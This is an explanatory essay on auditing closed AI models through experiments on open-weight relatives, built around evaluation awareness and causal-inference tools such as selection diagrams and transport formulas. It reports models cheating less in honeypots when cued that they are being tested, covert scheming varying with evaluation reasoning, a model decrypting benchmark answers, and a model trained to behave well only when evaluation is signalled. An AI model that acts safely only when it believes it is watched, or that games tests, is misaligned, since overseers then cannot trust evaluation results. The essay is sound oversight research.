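# Auditing Closed AI Models with Experiments on Open-Weight Relatives

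## What an auditor can learn from a closed model and from an open one

Auditors of an AI model, who usually did not build it, investigate what the model does and whether that is safe. Most of the leading language models are closed, meaning that they stay on the company's servers and auditors send them text and get text back through an interface. Other developers publish their models in full, so anyone with enough computing power can download one, record its internal calculations and alter them. Auditors can therefore study a closed model indirectly, by experimenting inside a published model that resembles it and combining the results with what they can observe of the closed model from outside.

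The target is the closed model that the safety claim is about. An open relative is a model with published weights that auditors study in place of the target because the two share an ancestor, a developer, a training method or a pattern of behaviour.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can query a model and examine its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. White-box access is full access, including the ability to train the model further on new examples. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Its advantage is that the evidence comes from the system under audit, and *From Transparency to Accountability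 and Back* (2024) argues on this basis that auditors should be guaranteed at least this level of access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) write that white-box access allows stronger attacks and a closer study of how the model works. An auditor can get white-box access by using an open relative of the closed model, but the evidence then comes from a different model.

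### Weights, activations and log-probabilities

A language model converts each token of the prompt, which is a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them. The numbers in these lists are the model's activations, which exist only while the model runs and differ from prompt to prompt. The weights are a far larger set of numbers, often many billions, that determine what each layer computes. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. Someone who downloads an open model gets its weights and can record or overwrite its activations while running it.

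At the top of the stack the model turns its final list, *z*, into a prediction of the next token. Every token *t* in the vocabulary has a stored list *u*ₜ of the same length. The model multiplies *z* and *u*ₜ entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the token a score, *z*·*u*ₜ. A standard formula, the softmax, converts all the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability:

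log P(*t*) = *z*·*u*ₜ − C

Here C depends on all the scores together and is the same for every token. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study from Meta of how well open models can explain closed ones, make use of what happens when one log-probability is subtracted from another. C drops out:

log P(yes) − log P(no) = *z*·(*u*_yes − *u*_no)

This difference is the log-odds. If an interface reports a probability of 60% for "yes" and 15% for "no", the log-odds are log 4, or about 1.39. This number exactly measures the model's final internal state along a single direction, the one that separates "yes" from "no". Log-probabilities therefore carry some information about the inside of a closed model, but very little, because the list *z* typically has thousands of entries and the auditor can't see the other directions or any of the earlier layers.

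Many interfaces withhold even this. At best they return log-probabilities for a handful of the likeliest tokens, and Chlenski and colleagues had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their comparison because those models return none. An auditor of such a model can only put the same prompt many times and count the answers. (The taxonomy above files log-probabilities under grey-box access. An auditor who receives them still only sends inputs and reads outputs, so for present purposes that is black-box access too.)

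### Experiments from outside

A black-box auditor can run real experiments. An auditor who controls the prompts can assign them at random, so differences in the prompts cause the differences in the answers, as in a randomised trial. Chlenski and colleagues did a version of this on closed models from OpenAI and Google by deleting one sentence of a prompt at a time and measuring how much the log-odds changed. This method measures each sentence's causal effect on the answer but, as they note, does not reveal the internal mechanism.

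The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a smaller example. Peralice tested two closed Anthropic models in a honeypot, a trap that gives the model an easy chance to cheat. Some runs had an extra line at the top of the prompt identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53% with the line and 57% without it. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

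An outside auditor of a closed model cannot set its internal states directly. The auditor can change only the text, from which the model computes its activations. Two prompts that differ by one line may produce activations that differ in many ways, and the auditor sees none of these differences.

### Reading internal states and changing them

Researchers with white-box access have four basic tools. One only reads activations. The other three are internal interventions, which change the activations while the model runs so that researchers can see how its behaviour changes.

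A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations, for instance whether a sentence is in French. If a simple probe succeeds, the activations carry the information, but the model may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) therefore says researchers should treat probes only as a source of hypotheses, which an intervention then has to confirm.

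In ablation, a researcher removes part of a model's computation by setting some activations to zero, or to their average over many prompts, and then checks what the model can no longer do. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, so the model may end up in a state that no real prompt would produce. Other components also sometimes take over the removed part's function, which makes that part look less important than it was.

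Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces activations with others from a second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, the researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one layer's activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that layer carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for each layer. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the patch doesn't change those features. With the same sentence in Italian as the second prompt, the researcher would trace the language instead. The results hold only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

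Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, or subtracts one, while the model generates its answer. The researcher has to find the direction beforehand but needs no second prompt during steering.

The difference between reading a state and changing it is clearest when the same direction is used for both. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) ran 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues through six open models. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activations within the pairs as the direction. To read the state, they measured how far the activations for a new prompt lay along this direction. At each model's best layer, this separated benchmark questions from ordinary conversations with an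 AUROC above 0.7. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen item of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen item of the other; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) To change the state, they added a multiple of the direction to the activations during generation. In the four models where they tried this, the answers scored 0.2 to 1.5 points higher on a 0-to-3 scale of how openly they referred to being tested.

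### An example: safe behaviour in tests

The example throughout is whether a closed model acts safely in tests partly because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. The term requires only that something in the model's processing differs between tests and ordinary use, and need not imply consciousness.

Models' ability to recognize tests is well established. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 AUROC, and the newest model in each closed family did best. Recognition can be very specific. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) documents cases in which the model worked out that it was being tested and decrypted the answers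 to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

Li and colleagues do not address whether recognizing a test makes a model behave more safely in it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with a worked example. An evaluation finds that a model schemes, or covertly works against its instructions, in 5% of cases, and the safety claim is that the rate in real use stays below 10%. If being in a test lowers the scheming rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25% and the claim is false, although the evaluation seemed to confirm it.

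peralice saw a possible case of this. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the honeypots in an unfinished benchmark, averaging about 10% where the next most honest model cheated about 30% of the time. Then it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. One task proves little. Nor does the gap always run in the worrying direction: Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable production situations, and all six did worse in the evaluations.

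### Why prompts alone may not answer it

An auditor can check whether a model behaves differently in tests by adding a line that tells it that it is in one. This line hardly changed how often Fable 5.1 cheated. The cheating rates can't distinguish between three explanations: the model may behave the same whether or not it is in a test, it may have already treated the honeypot as a test, or it may have treated the honeypot as real despite the line.

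A large reaction is also hard to interpret. Hsu and Arnesen found that stating that an evaluation was under way made no significant difference to performance. Naming the evaluation's objective did make a significant difference, and correct and incorrect objectives shifted performance in opposite directions. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentions both a benchmark and what it measures, so the change could have come from recognition of a test or from a hint about which conduct would count.

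*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it thinks it is in a test suggests to the model that it is. The answers also depend on the wording. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions, chosen because it worked well on one model, could understate another model's ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08 AUROC.

An auditor could instead wait for the model to mention the test unprompted, but a model's silence is weak evidence that it hasn't recognized the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic read its own model's activations and found signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with under 1% in real conversations. They conclude that relying on what models write substantially undercounts recognition.

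A careful auditor with only outside access can still learn a lot by giving a model the same task in a test-like setting and in one that resembles ordinary use. This comparison shows whether behaviour differs and by how much, but not why, since a more realistic setting changes many things besides the chance that the model takes it for a test. It would help to hold the prompt fixed and change only whether the model recognises it as a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research came close to this with a closed model. Covert behaviour went up when the experimenters suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and went down when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated. An outside auditor can intervene this way in an open relative, but not in a closed model available only through its interface.

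### Two inferences

Suppose an auditor finds a direction in an open relative's activations that separates tests from ordinary use. Drawing a conclusion about the closed model's behaviour from this finding requires two inferences. The first is that a model acts more safely when its activations look "test-like" than it otherwise would. The second is that what holds inside the open relative also holds inside the closed model.

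Even within a single model, a probe's reading can fail to predict behaviour. Heidari and colleagues compared their probe's reading for each prompt with what the model then wrote. The correlation never rose above 0.19, and in four of the six models the best layer did worse than a random direction. At least 94% of the answers showed no sign of test awareness, which left little for any probe to predict, so the low correlation is weaker evidence against the probe than it first appears. Steering along the same direction did change what the models wrote, so a direction can influence a model's output even when it predicts that output poorly. Even a probe that accurately predicted what a model writes about tests would not show that the model behaves more safely in them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, separates the question of whether a model detects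 a test from whether detection changes its safety-relevant behaviour.

Even an auditor with full access to the target still has to work out how an internal measure relates to behaviour. Anthropic can read the activations of its own Claude Mythos 5.2, so it did not have to draw inferences from an open relative. In 43% of its audit transcripts, a judge model connected an internal awareness of being tested to a concrete choice that Mythos made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

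An auditor might show conclusively that steering an open relative away from "test" makes it cheat more, and still not know whether the same is true of the target, which may encode tests differently or use that information differently. Chlenski and colleagues found that models giving the same answer are often influenced by different parts of the prompt, so similar answers don't guarantee similar workings.

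## Stating the claim and the assumptions that would make it answerable

The claim that a closed model acts safely in tests because it recognises them can mean several things, and each meaning calls for different evidence. An auditor therefore has to start by choosing the quantity to estimate, or estimand, which *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines as something that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. The value of a clear estimand may still be impossible to find, so the auditor also has to work out which data and assumptions would determine it.

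### Four safety claims as estimands

The running example needs only three variables. X is the framing of a prompt, either test-like or deployment-like (resembling ordinary use). M is the model's internal awareness of being tested, treated for simplicity as either on or off. Y is an unsafe act.

An auditor might claim that the target model has an internal state, M, that registers when the model is being tested and makes it behave more safely. The estimand is the target's rate of unsafe behaviour with M off minus its rate with M on, everything else being equal. A difference of zero would mean that recognising tests has no effect on the model's safety.

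Or the auditor might claim that the unsafe rate in ordinary use stays below a bound, say 10%. The estimand is then the rate of Y over the prompts that users actually send. M doesn't appear in it, though M can still matter for estimating it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models whose behaviour depends on a hidden two-valued state that is rare in tests and common in use. One of the paper's illustrations is a self-driving car that hardly ever met snow in testing and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. The risk in use is

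R = *p*·ℓ₁ + (1 − *p*)·ℓ₀

where *p* is the share of inputs in use that put the system in the dangerous state, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the average losses inside and outside that state. In the running example, the dangerous state is M off.

A claim about a safeguard needs more evidence when it names a mechanism. Suppose a company adds a line to every prompt saying that reviewers will check the model's conduct, and claims that the line works by increasing the model's awareness of being tested (M). Showing that the line lowers the unsafe rate isn't enough, since it could also work by reminding the model of its rules. To separate the two routes, Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines the natural direct effect, which is the effect of adding the line while M keeps whatever value it would have had without the line. If the natural direct effect is zero, the line works entirely through M.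 This matters because a line that works only by suggesting a test could stop working once the model learned that every prompt contains it.

Finally, the auditor might claim that the target would stay safe if M were off. The estimand is the rate at which the target behaves unsafely with M off, which is the rate to expect from a model convinced that nobody is testing it.

All four estimands also depend on who decides that an act is unsafe, so a claim that doesn't name the judge doesn't fully specify an estimand. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of internal interventions in models that call software tools, an intervention meant to suppress violations in Llama-3.1-70B lowered the violation rate by 12 to 39 percentage points, depending on which AI judge scored the results.

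### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with refusal, where a model declines to follow a prompt.

Questions at the first level are about association, such as whether certain activations occur together with refusal. A probe can answer this, but it can't show whether the layer computes refusal, because something in an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusal.

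The second level is about intervention. Pearl writes do(M = off) for setting M to off from outside, rather than observing cases where M happens to be off. If replacing a layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that intervening there changes refusal under the test conditions. The model may have other routes to the same refusal, so the experiment doesn't show that this is the only refusal mechanism. It also doesn't show that the result would hold for a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's training.

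The third level consists of counterfactuals, which are questions about one particular case. For example, if a model complied with a harmful prompt, what change to its activations would have made it refuse that prompt? To answer, the researcher has to infer what was particular about that run, make the change, and recompute the output while holding the rest fixed. This requires a causal model of the network that specifies what to hold fixed. Activation patching only makes the change, so Joshi and colleagues place it at the second level.

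Evidence from one level does not support claims at the level above. A bound on the unsafe rate is a first-level claim if the auditor can sample prompts from ordinary use. The claims that a mechanism exists and that behaviour would stay safe with M off are second-level claims about M. The safeguard claim is at the third level because the natural direct effect involves the value that M would have had in the same case without the safeguard. Pearl also defines a second-level version, the controlled direct effect, in which the experimenter fixes M at a chosen value and changes only X. This effect is easier to establish, but the auditor learns less from it about how the safeguard works when M is not fixed.

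Access determines which of these an auditor can reach. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) offers a framework for deciding when a closed model is good enough for a given inference, and criticizes researchers for often leaving that choice unexamined. Here the auditor can intervene on X in both models but on M only in the open relative, so all the second-level evidence about M comes from the relative rather than the closed model being audited.

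Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence allows, even when they study a single open model. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers about the internal workings of models and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They attribute this to the field's young terminology, not to unreliable findings. Lin and Liu (2026) looked for sections stating the assumptions behind a causal claim and found none in ten papers or in a further 30. The result for the 30 papers is weaker evidence because the two coders saw only abstracts and publication details, where few authors would put such a section.

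Lin and Liu write that "validation is not identification" and cite work by Makelov and colleagues, who patched what looked like the right direction for a feature and saw the expected change in behaviour. Activating a different direction, at right angles to the first, then produced the same change. The successful patch validated the first direction without showing that the model relied on it.

### Identifiability

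Such cases lack identifiability, for which *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives the standard definition. A causal quantity is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two systems that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data also have the same value of the quantity. We can therefore prove that a quantity is not identifiable by describing two systems that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data but differ in the quantity. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two systems, because both would produce it.

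*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces much of the unreliability of interpretability research to this problem. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity using a standard analysis. In a similar experiment, the paper uses a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights, so it has learned nothing. A simple probe could still predict the sentiment of film reviews from the model's activations with some accuracy.

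A multiple-comparison correction or a comparison with a random network can catch errors of this kind. *Dead Salmons* distinguishes two deeper problems that these checks don't fix. Underspecification means many explanations fit the same observations, and it mostly affects methods that only predict. Overdetermination means several pathways inside the network are each sufficient for the behaviour, and it also affects experiments, particularly ablation.

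Collecting a new kind of data can help when collecting more of the same kind cannot. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026) treats the design of an evaluation as an identification problem and works through an artificial case with seven possible policies, or ways a model might respond. An evaluator who uses only the base version of each question cannot tell any of the seven apart, so any estimate has to give them all the same value, but one who uses the full set of variants can distinguish all seven. An auditor can do this kind of check on paper before sending any prompts.

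### Selection diagrams and transport formulas

Using an open relative adds a second system, so the auditor also needs assumptions about how the two systems differ. Pearl and Bareinboim developed a method for this with medical and social studies in mind. Their basic example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the solution is to take the Los Angeles results for each age group and weight them by New York's ages. With P for Los Angeles, P′ for New York and *z* for age:

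P′(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_z P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) · P′(*z*)

Suppose a drug causes a side effect in 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If 20% of people in Los Angeles are older, the overall rate there is 14%. If half of New Yorkers are older, the formula gives a rate of 20% there.

The formula assumes that age-specific effects are the same in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim show how easily a similar assumption fails when age is replaced with language skill, which is correlated with age but doesn't influence the outcome. Suppose that neither study recorded age and that New Yorkers have better language skills. If the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers simply learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment. If New Yorkers have better skills because they are older, the unadjusted result is wrong for New York. The recorded data fit both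 explanations, so an investigator can't choose the right formula from them alone.

A selection diagram records what the investigator assumes about how two systems differ. It starts as a causal graph that both systems share, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The investigator then adds a node S pointing at every variable whose mechanism might differ between the systems. Leaving S off a variable means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both. An investigator who knows nothing about how the systems compare has to put an S on every variable, and then no experimental result carries over from one system to the other.

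An effect is transportable if the diagram allows the investigator to compute its value in the target from three things: observations of the source, experiments on the source, and observations of the target. In the case closest to the running example, a variable M lies between X and Y, and the two systems differ only in how M responds to X. The formula becomes

P′(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_m P(*y* | do(*x*), *m*) · P′(*m* | do(*x*))

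The first factor comes from experiments on the source, and the second describes how M responds in the target. For M, Pearl and Bareinboim have in mind a biomarker such as cholesterol, which doctors can measure in both populations.

### Surrogate experiments and data fusion

An experiment on M can sometimes stand in for an experiment on X. Causal theorists call this a surrogate experiment: the investigator wants the effect of one variable but can only manipulate another. Tikka and Karvanen (2018), in *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability*, study the related case in which an earlier experiment manipulated the right variable but measured the wrong outcome. Suppose that X affects Z and Z affects Y, and that hidden causes make the observational data insufficient by themselves. An earlier experiment on X recorded Z but not Y. In the graphs that Tikka and Karvanen consider, the investigator can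 still compute the effect of X on Y:

P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_z P(*y* | *x*, *z*) · P(*z* | do(*x*))

The old experiment supplies the second factor and ordinary observation supplies the first. Neither source would have been enough alone.

Data fusion is the general name for combining sources in this way. As *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) describes it, the investigator specifies a causal question, a graph and the available datasets. An algorithm then either returns a formula that answers the question from those datasets or reports failure. For the problems these algorithms cover, failure proves that no such formula exists without stronger assumptions. *A General Identification Algorithm For Data Fusion Problems Under Systematic Selection* (Lee, Ghassami and Shpitser, 2024) mentions two other options, settling for bounds or adding another dataset.

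Lee and colleagues also warn that the cases in a dataset may not be a random sample. They discuss two sources, one from New York's public schools and one from an experiment elsewhere, that gave significantly different estimates of the effect of class size on test scores, probably because they covered different kinds of pupil. An auditor would have the same problem if they tested the relative only on prompts that it readily recognised as tests, and the target on a broader set.

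Testing several relatives doesn't remove the need for a diagram. *PRISM* reports that activation interventions raised violations by 76 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 4 in Ministral3-14B and 28 in Llama-3.1-70B. The average, 36 points, is far from the result in two of the three models, and nothing suggests it would be right for a fourth. Pearl describes such pooling as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". An auditor should first decide which relatives share the relevant mechanism with the target, then estimate the effect only from those.

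### The diagram for the running example

The auditor wants to know the target's unsafe rate with M off. The data consist of internal interventions on the relative and randomly assigned prompts to the target. The simplest selection diagram that makes the question answerable is this:

```
                      S
                      ↓
X (framing)  →  M (awareness)  →  Y (unsafe act)
```

The S above M means that the target may recognise tests more or less often than the relative does. The missing arrows represent the important assumptions.

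- No S points at Y. Given the same state of M, the target acts unsafely as often as the relative.
- No arrow runs from X to Y. Framing influences unsafe behaviour only by changing M.
- M and Y have no hidden common cause. Blatantly dangerous requests, for instance, might make a model suspect a test and also make it refuse for unrelated reasons. The cases in which M came on by itself would then be safer than M alone could make them, and the results of forcing M on in the relative would not describe them.

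Now suppose that the open relative acts unsafely in 5% of cases with M set on and in 25% with M set off. The target acts unsafely on 7% of test-like prompts and 17% of deployment-like prompts. (These numbers are invented too.) Under the three assumptions, each of the target's rates is a mixture of 5% and 25%. If *a* is the share of test-like prompts on which M is on, then

7 = 5*a* + 25(1 − *a*)

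so *a* = 18/20, or 90%. The same equation with 17 on the left gives 8/20, or 40%. The target is aware of being tested on nine in ten test-like prompts and still on four in ten prompts that resemble ordinary use.

This uses Pearl and Bareinboim's formula in reverse. Their investigator measures M in the target and computes Y, whereas the auditor of a closed model sees Y and works back to M. The shares of 90% and 40% depend on the target's data, but the answer to the original question does not. With M off, the target's unsafe rate is 25% because the relative's is 25% and the diagram has no arrow from S to Y. If the auditor adds that arrow, they can no longer infer the target's rate from the relative's.

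The assumptions are useful because they let us predict the unsafe rate for prompts that nobody has tried. If a group of users sends prompts that leave M off 80% of the time, Srivastava's formula gives an unsafe rate of 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 5%, or 21%. The assumptions also imply that no framing could push the rate above 25%, which is the rate when M is always off.

For the same reason, results from the target could refute the assumptions. If the auditor tried another framing and observed a rate of 30%, too far above 25% to be chance, at least one assumption would be false, because no mixture of 5% and 25% makes 30%. The result wouldn't show which one. But with two framings and two unknown shares, any pair of rates between 5% and 25% fits the assumptions, so the observed 7% and 17% do little to confirm them.

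### A second target with the same answers

Suppose M does nothing in another closed model. This model may still recognise tests, but something in the wording of test-like prompts, such as a mention of rules, makes it cautious instead. It acts unsafely on 7% of test-like prompts and 17% of deployment-like prompts, whatever the state of M.

| Quantity | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate, test-like prompts | 7% | 7% |
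| Unsafe rate, deployment-like prompts | 17% | 17% |
| Test-like prompts, M switched off | 25% | 7% |
| Deployment-like prompts, M switched off | 25% | 17% |
| Natural direct effect of test-like framing | 0 | −10 points |

An auditor who sends a million prompts in each framing will get estimates very close to 7% and 17%, but still won't know which of the two models is answering. By Pearl and Bareinboim's definition, the auditor cannot identify the unsafe rate with M off, the effect of M, or the share of the safeguard's effect that runs through M from these data. Of the four safety claims, the auditor can settle only the bound on the unsafe rate, and only if the deployment-like prompts represent ordinary use.

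With a ceiling of 20%, the claim that behaviour would stay safe if M were turned off is true of the second target and false of the first.

A third framing could rule out the first target by giving a rate outside the range from 5% to 25%, but it could never rule out the second, whose rate for each framing can be anything. More varied prompting can therefore refute the claim that M protects against unsafe behaviour, but cannot prove it. The auditor distinguishes the two targets by relying on the diagram, which excludes the second by assumption.

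In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a general version of this for models that can respond to signs of being evaluated. Santos-Grueiro calls two hypotheses about such a model indistinguishable if they imply the same distribution over everything the evaluator can observe. Good behaviour in a finite evaluation then shows only that the model belongs to a set of models that behave well there, some of which may behave quite differently elsewhere. To show that such models exist, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to comply whenever a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour diverged when the signal was only implicit.

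Srivastava's impossibility results concern a different obstacle, which is that the dangerous state is so rare in tests that the evaluator will probably never encounter it, though a large enough sample would eventually reveal it. In the running example, M is off in one out of ten test-like prompts, so the auditor encounters the dangerous state often but can't tell when.

Both papers conclude that evaluators need more than inputs and outputs, such as access to internal states. When evaluators examine an open relative's internal states instead, their findings apply to the target only if the assumption linking the two models holds.

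### What weaker assumptions still buy

The auditor can assume that the target's rate with M off is within *e* percentage points of 25%, rather than exactly 25%. If the safety claim is that this rate is below 30%, the assumption supports the claim only when *e* is less than 5, because the rate could be as high as 25 + *e*. Readers who doubt the claim can then dispute whether the two models' rates are really that close.

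The estimates of awareness also shift. If the true rate with M off is 20% and the rate with M on stays at 5%, then M is on in 87% of test-like prompts and 20% of deployment-like prompts. If the true rate with M off is 30%, the figures are 92% and 52%. So when *e* is 5, the auditor can still say that the target usually recognises test-like prompts, but can say little about how often it suspects a test in ordinary use.

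The target's own data do little to limit *e*. If we assume just that framing acts only through M and that the rate with M on is 5%, the rate with M off must be at least 17%, because otherwise the mixture could not reach 17%. It could be as high as 100%, since a target that always acts unsafely when M is off would produce the same 7% and 17% if M were on in about 98% and 87% of cases. The support for the 30% ceiling comes only from the relative.

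"The same effect" also needs a definition. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues distinguish two versions in medicine (*Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects to a target population*, 2019). In the stronger version, two populations have the same outcomes without treatment and the same outcomes with it. In the weaker version, they share only some measure of the effect, such as the difference or ratio between the outcome rates with and without treatment. Selection diagrams need the stronger version. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider this a very strong assumption, and it goes beyond what clinical scientists have usually thought necessary.

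In the running example, the choice between a difference and a ratio affects whether the 30% ceiling is sure to hold. The relative's rates of 5% and 25% differ by 20 points and have a ratio of 5. If the target shares only the difference, its rate with M on must be between 0% and 7%, because a higher rate could not produce the observed 7%. Its rate with M off is then between 20% and 27%, and the ceiling holds. If the target shares only the ratio, its rate with M off can be anything from 17% to 35%, and the ceiling may fail. Nothing in the data favours the difference over the ratio, so an auditor who reports that "the effect carries over" has to say which of the two they assume is shared.

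It would be rash to assume without evidence that *e* is below 5. The effects in *PRISM* ranged from 4 to 76 points across three open models. The spread among close relatives may be much smaller, because those effects concern a different behaviour and the models come from three different developers. An auditor can get evidence by treating one open model as if it were closed, using the others to predict its rate with M off, and then turning M off in that model to measure the prediction's error.

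### Are these assumptions reasonable for neural networks?

Pearl and Bareinboim assume that the two systems share a causal graph. This is often reasonable for two cities, since people in both have the same biology, but neural networks are harder to compare. *Dead Salmons* points out that a network, together with a set of inputs, is already a causal model, with the activations as its variables and the sequence of computations as its graph. At this level of detail, two networks with different numbers of layers have different graphs. The chain from X through M to Y summarizes many millions of computations, and it might describe one network well and the other badly.

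In the target, for instance, Y could cause M instead. The model might first become likely to refuse and then, partly for that reason, classify the prompt as a test. Pearl and Bareinboim leave aside cases in which the two systems differ in the direction of causation. The target might also have a second pathway that takes over when M is off. It would then respond to an intervention on M much like the second target above, even though M was affecting Y before the intervention.

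The assumption that both models have the same variable M is at least as strong. In the relative, researchers construct M, typically as a direction in the activations of one layer, and switch it off by subtracting some multiple of that direction. Joshi and colleagues note that such an intervention may also change how the rest of the network processes the variable, so part of the measured effect may come from the procedure rather than from removing M. A direction can also mix several concepts. For example, a direction meant to represent "this is a test" might also largely represent "someone in authority is watching". The 25% is therefore the unsafe rate under one procedure at one strength, and nobody has specified which procedure would count as switching M off in the target.

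Finding what looks like the same variable in two places is weak evidence that it does the same thing in both. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) examined translation in Google's open models Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features. In each model, 22 features turned up in all four settings compared. When the researchers intervened on these features, only one per model had the expected effect on translation. The other 21 had effects that were small, changed sign between settings, or went in the wrong direction. If recurring features so often lack a consistent effect within a single model, an auditor can't assume that a feature found in two models has the same effect in both.

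Pearl and Bareinboim reply to those who find such assumptions too strong to be worth making that anyone who applies a result to a new setting relies on some assumption about what the two settings share, whether or not they state it. The usual practice, they write, is to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A list of things that could go wrong makes an author look careful, but doesn't tell readers what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold. An explicit assumption attracts more criticism because critics can see what to attack.

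Lin and Liu propose this as a norm for interpretability papers. They ask authors to say whether their claim is causal, name the strategy meant to identify it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. In the running example, the auditor could claim that the target's unsafe rate with M off is below 30%, based on a rate of 25% in an open relative. The auditor would also state the assumption that the two models share the mechanism from M to Y, report having checked that the target's observed rates lie between 5% and 25%, and agree to withdraw the claim if the two models could differ by 5 points or more.

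Some researchers think this is more theory than the work needs. Joshi and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view of Nanda and colleagues, who judge interpretability methods by how well they perform on carefully chosen practical tasks. On this view, a steering method is validated if it works, whatever it identifies. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task justifies confidence elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task and fail on the real one. The pragmatic view has considerable merit for developers who can test a method on the model they intend to use it on. Outside auditors of closed models can only test whether an intervention works on the open-weight relative, and the second target in the example shows how little they may be able to conclude from that about the closed model.

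Once the assumptions are stated, an auditor can test them, but mostly in models other than the target. In the open relative, the auditor can check that framing acts only through M by holding M on or off and changing the framing. The unsafe rate should stay at 5% or 25% under every framing. If it changes, the diagram needs an arrow from X to Y, and the awareness figures for the target are no longer supported. The auditor can test the shared-mechanism assumption by comparing one open model with another. In the target itself, the auditor can check only whether the rates stay between 5% and 25%, and the second target also passes that test.

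## Choosing an open relative

The answer in the running example depends on the assumption that the target acts unsafely as often as the open relative when M (awareness of being tested) is in the same state in both models. Prompting the target can't confirm this, so the auditor needs another reason to believe it. The usual reason is kinship, meaning that the two models share some aspect of how they were built or trained. Some kinds of kinship support the assumption much more strongly than others.

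### What each kind of kinship can justify

Two models share base weights when one descends from the other or both descend from the same pretrained model. For example, a company might download an open model, train it further on its own examples (fine-tuning) and sell access to the result. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes the model's behaviour only modestly, so a direction an auditor finds in the parent may keep its meaning in the child. Some weaknesses also pass from parent to child. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which prompts optimised to attack a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimised on unrelated models.

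However, much of a model's training in what to refuse happens after pretraining. Two models with the same base could represent "this is a test" in the same way but react to it differently. Shared base weights are therefore good evidence that the target has the same M, but weaker evidence that M has the same effect on unsafe behaviour, unless the later training was also similar.

Models from one developer may have different base weights but similar data, filters and training methods. This similarity makes an open model a sensible source of hypotheses about a closed model from the same developer. It might also justify guessing that the target's unsafe rate with M off is near the relative's 25%, but we can't infer from it how near.

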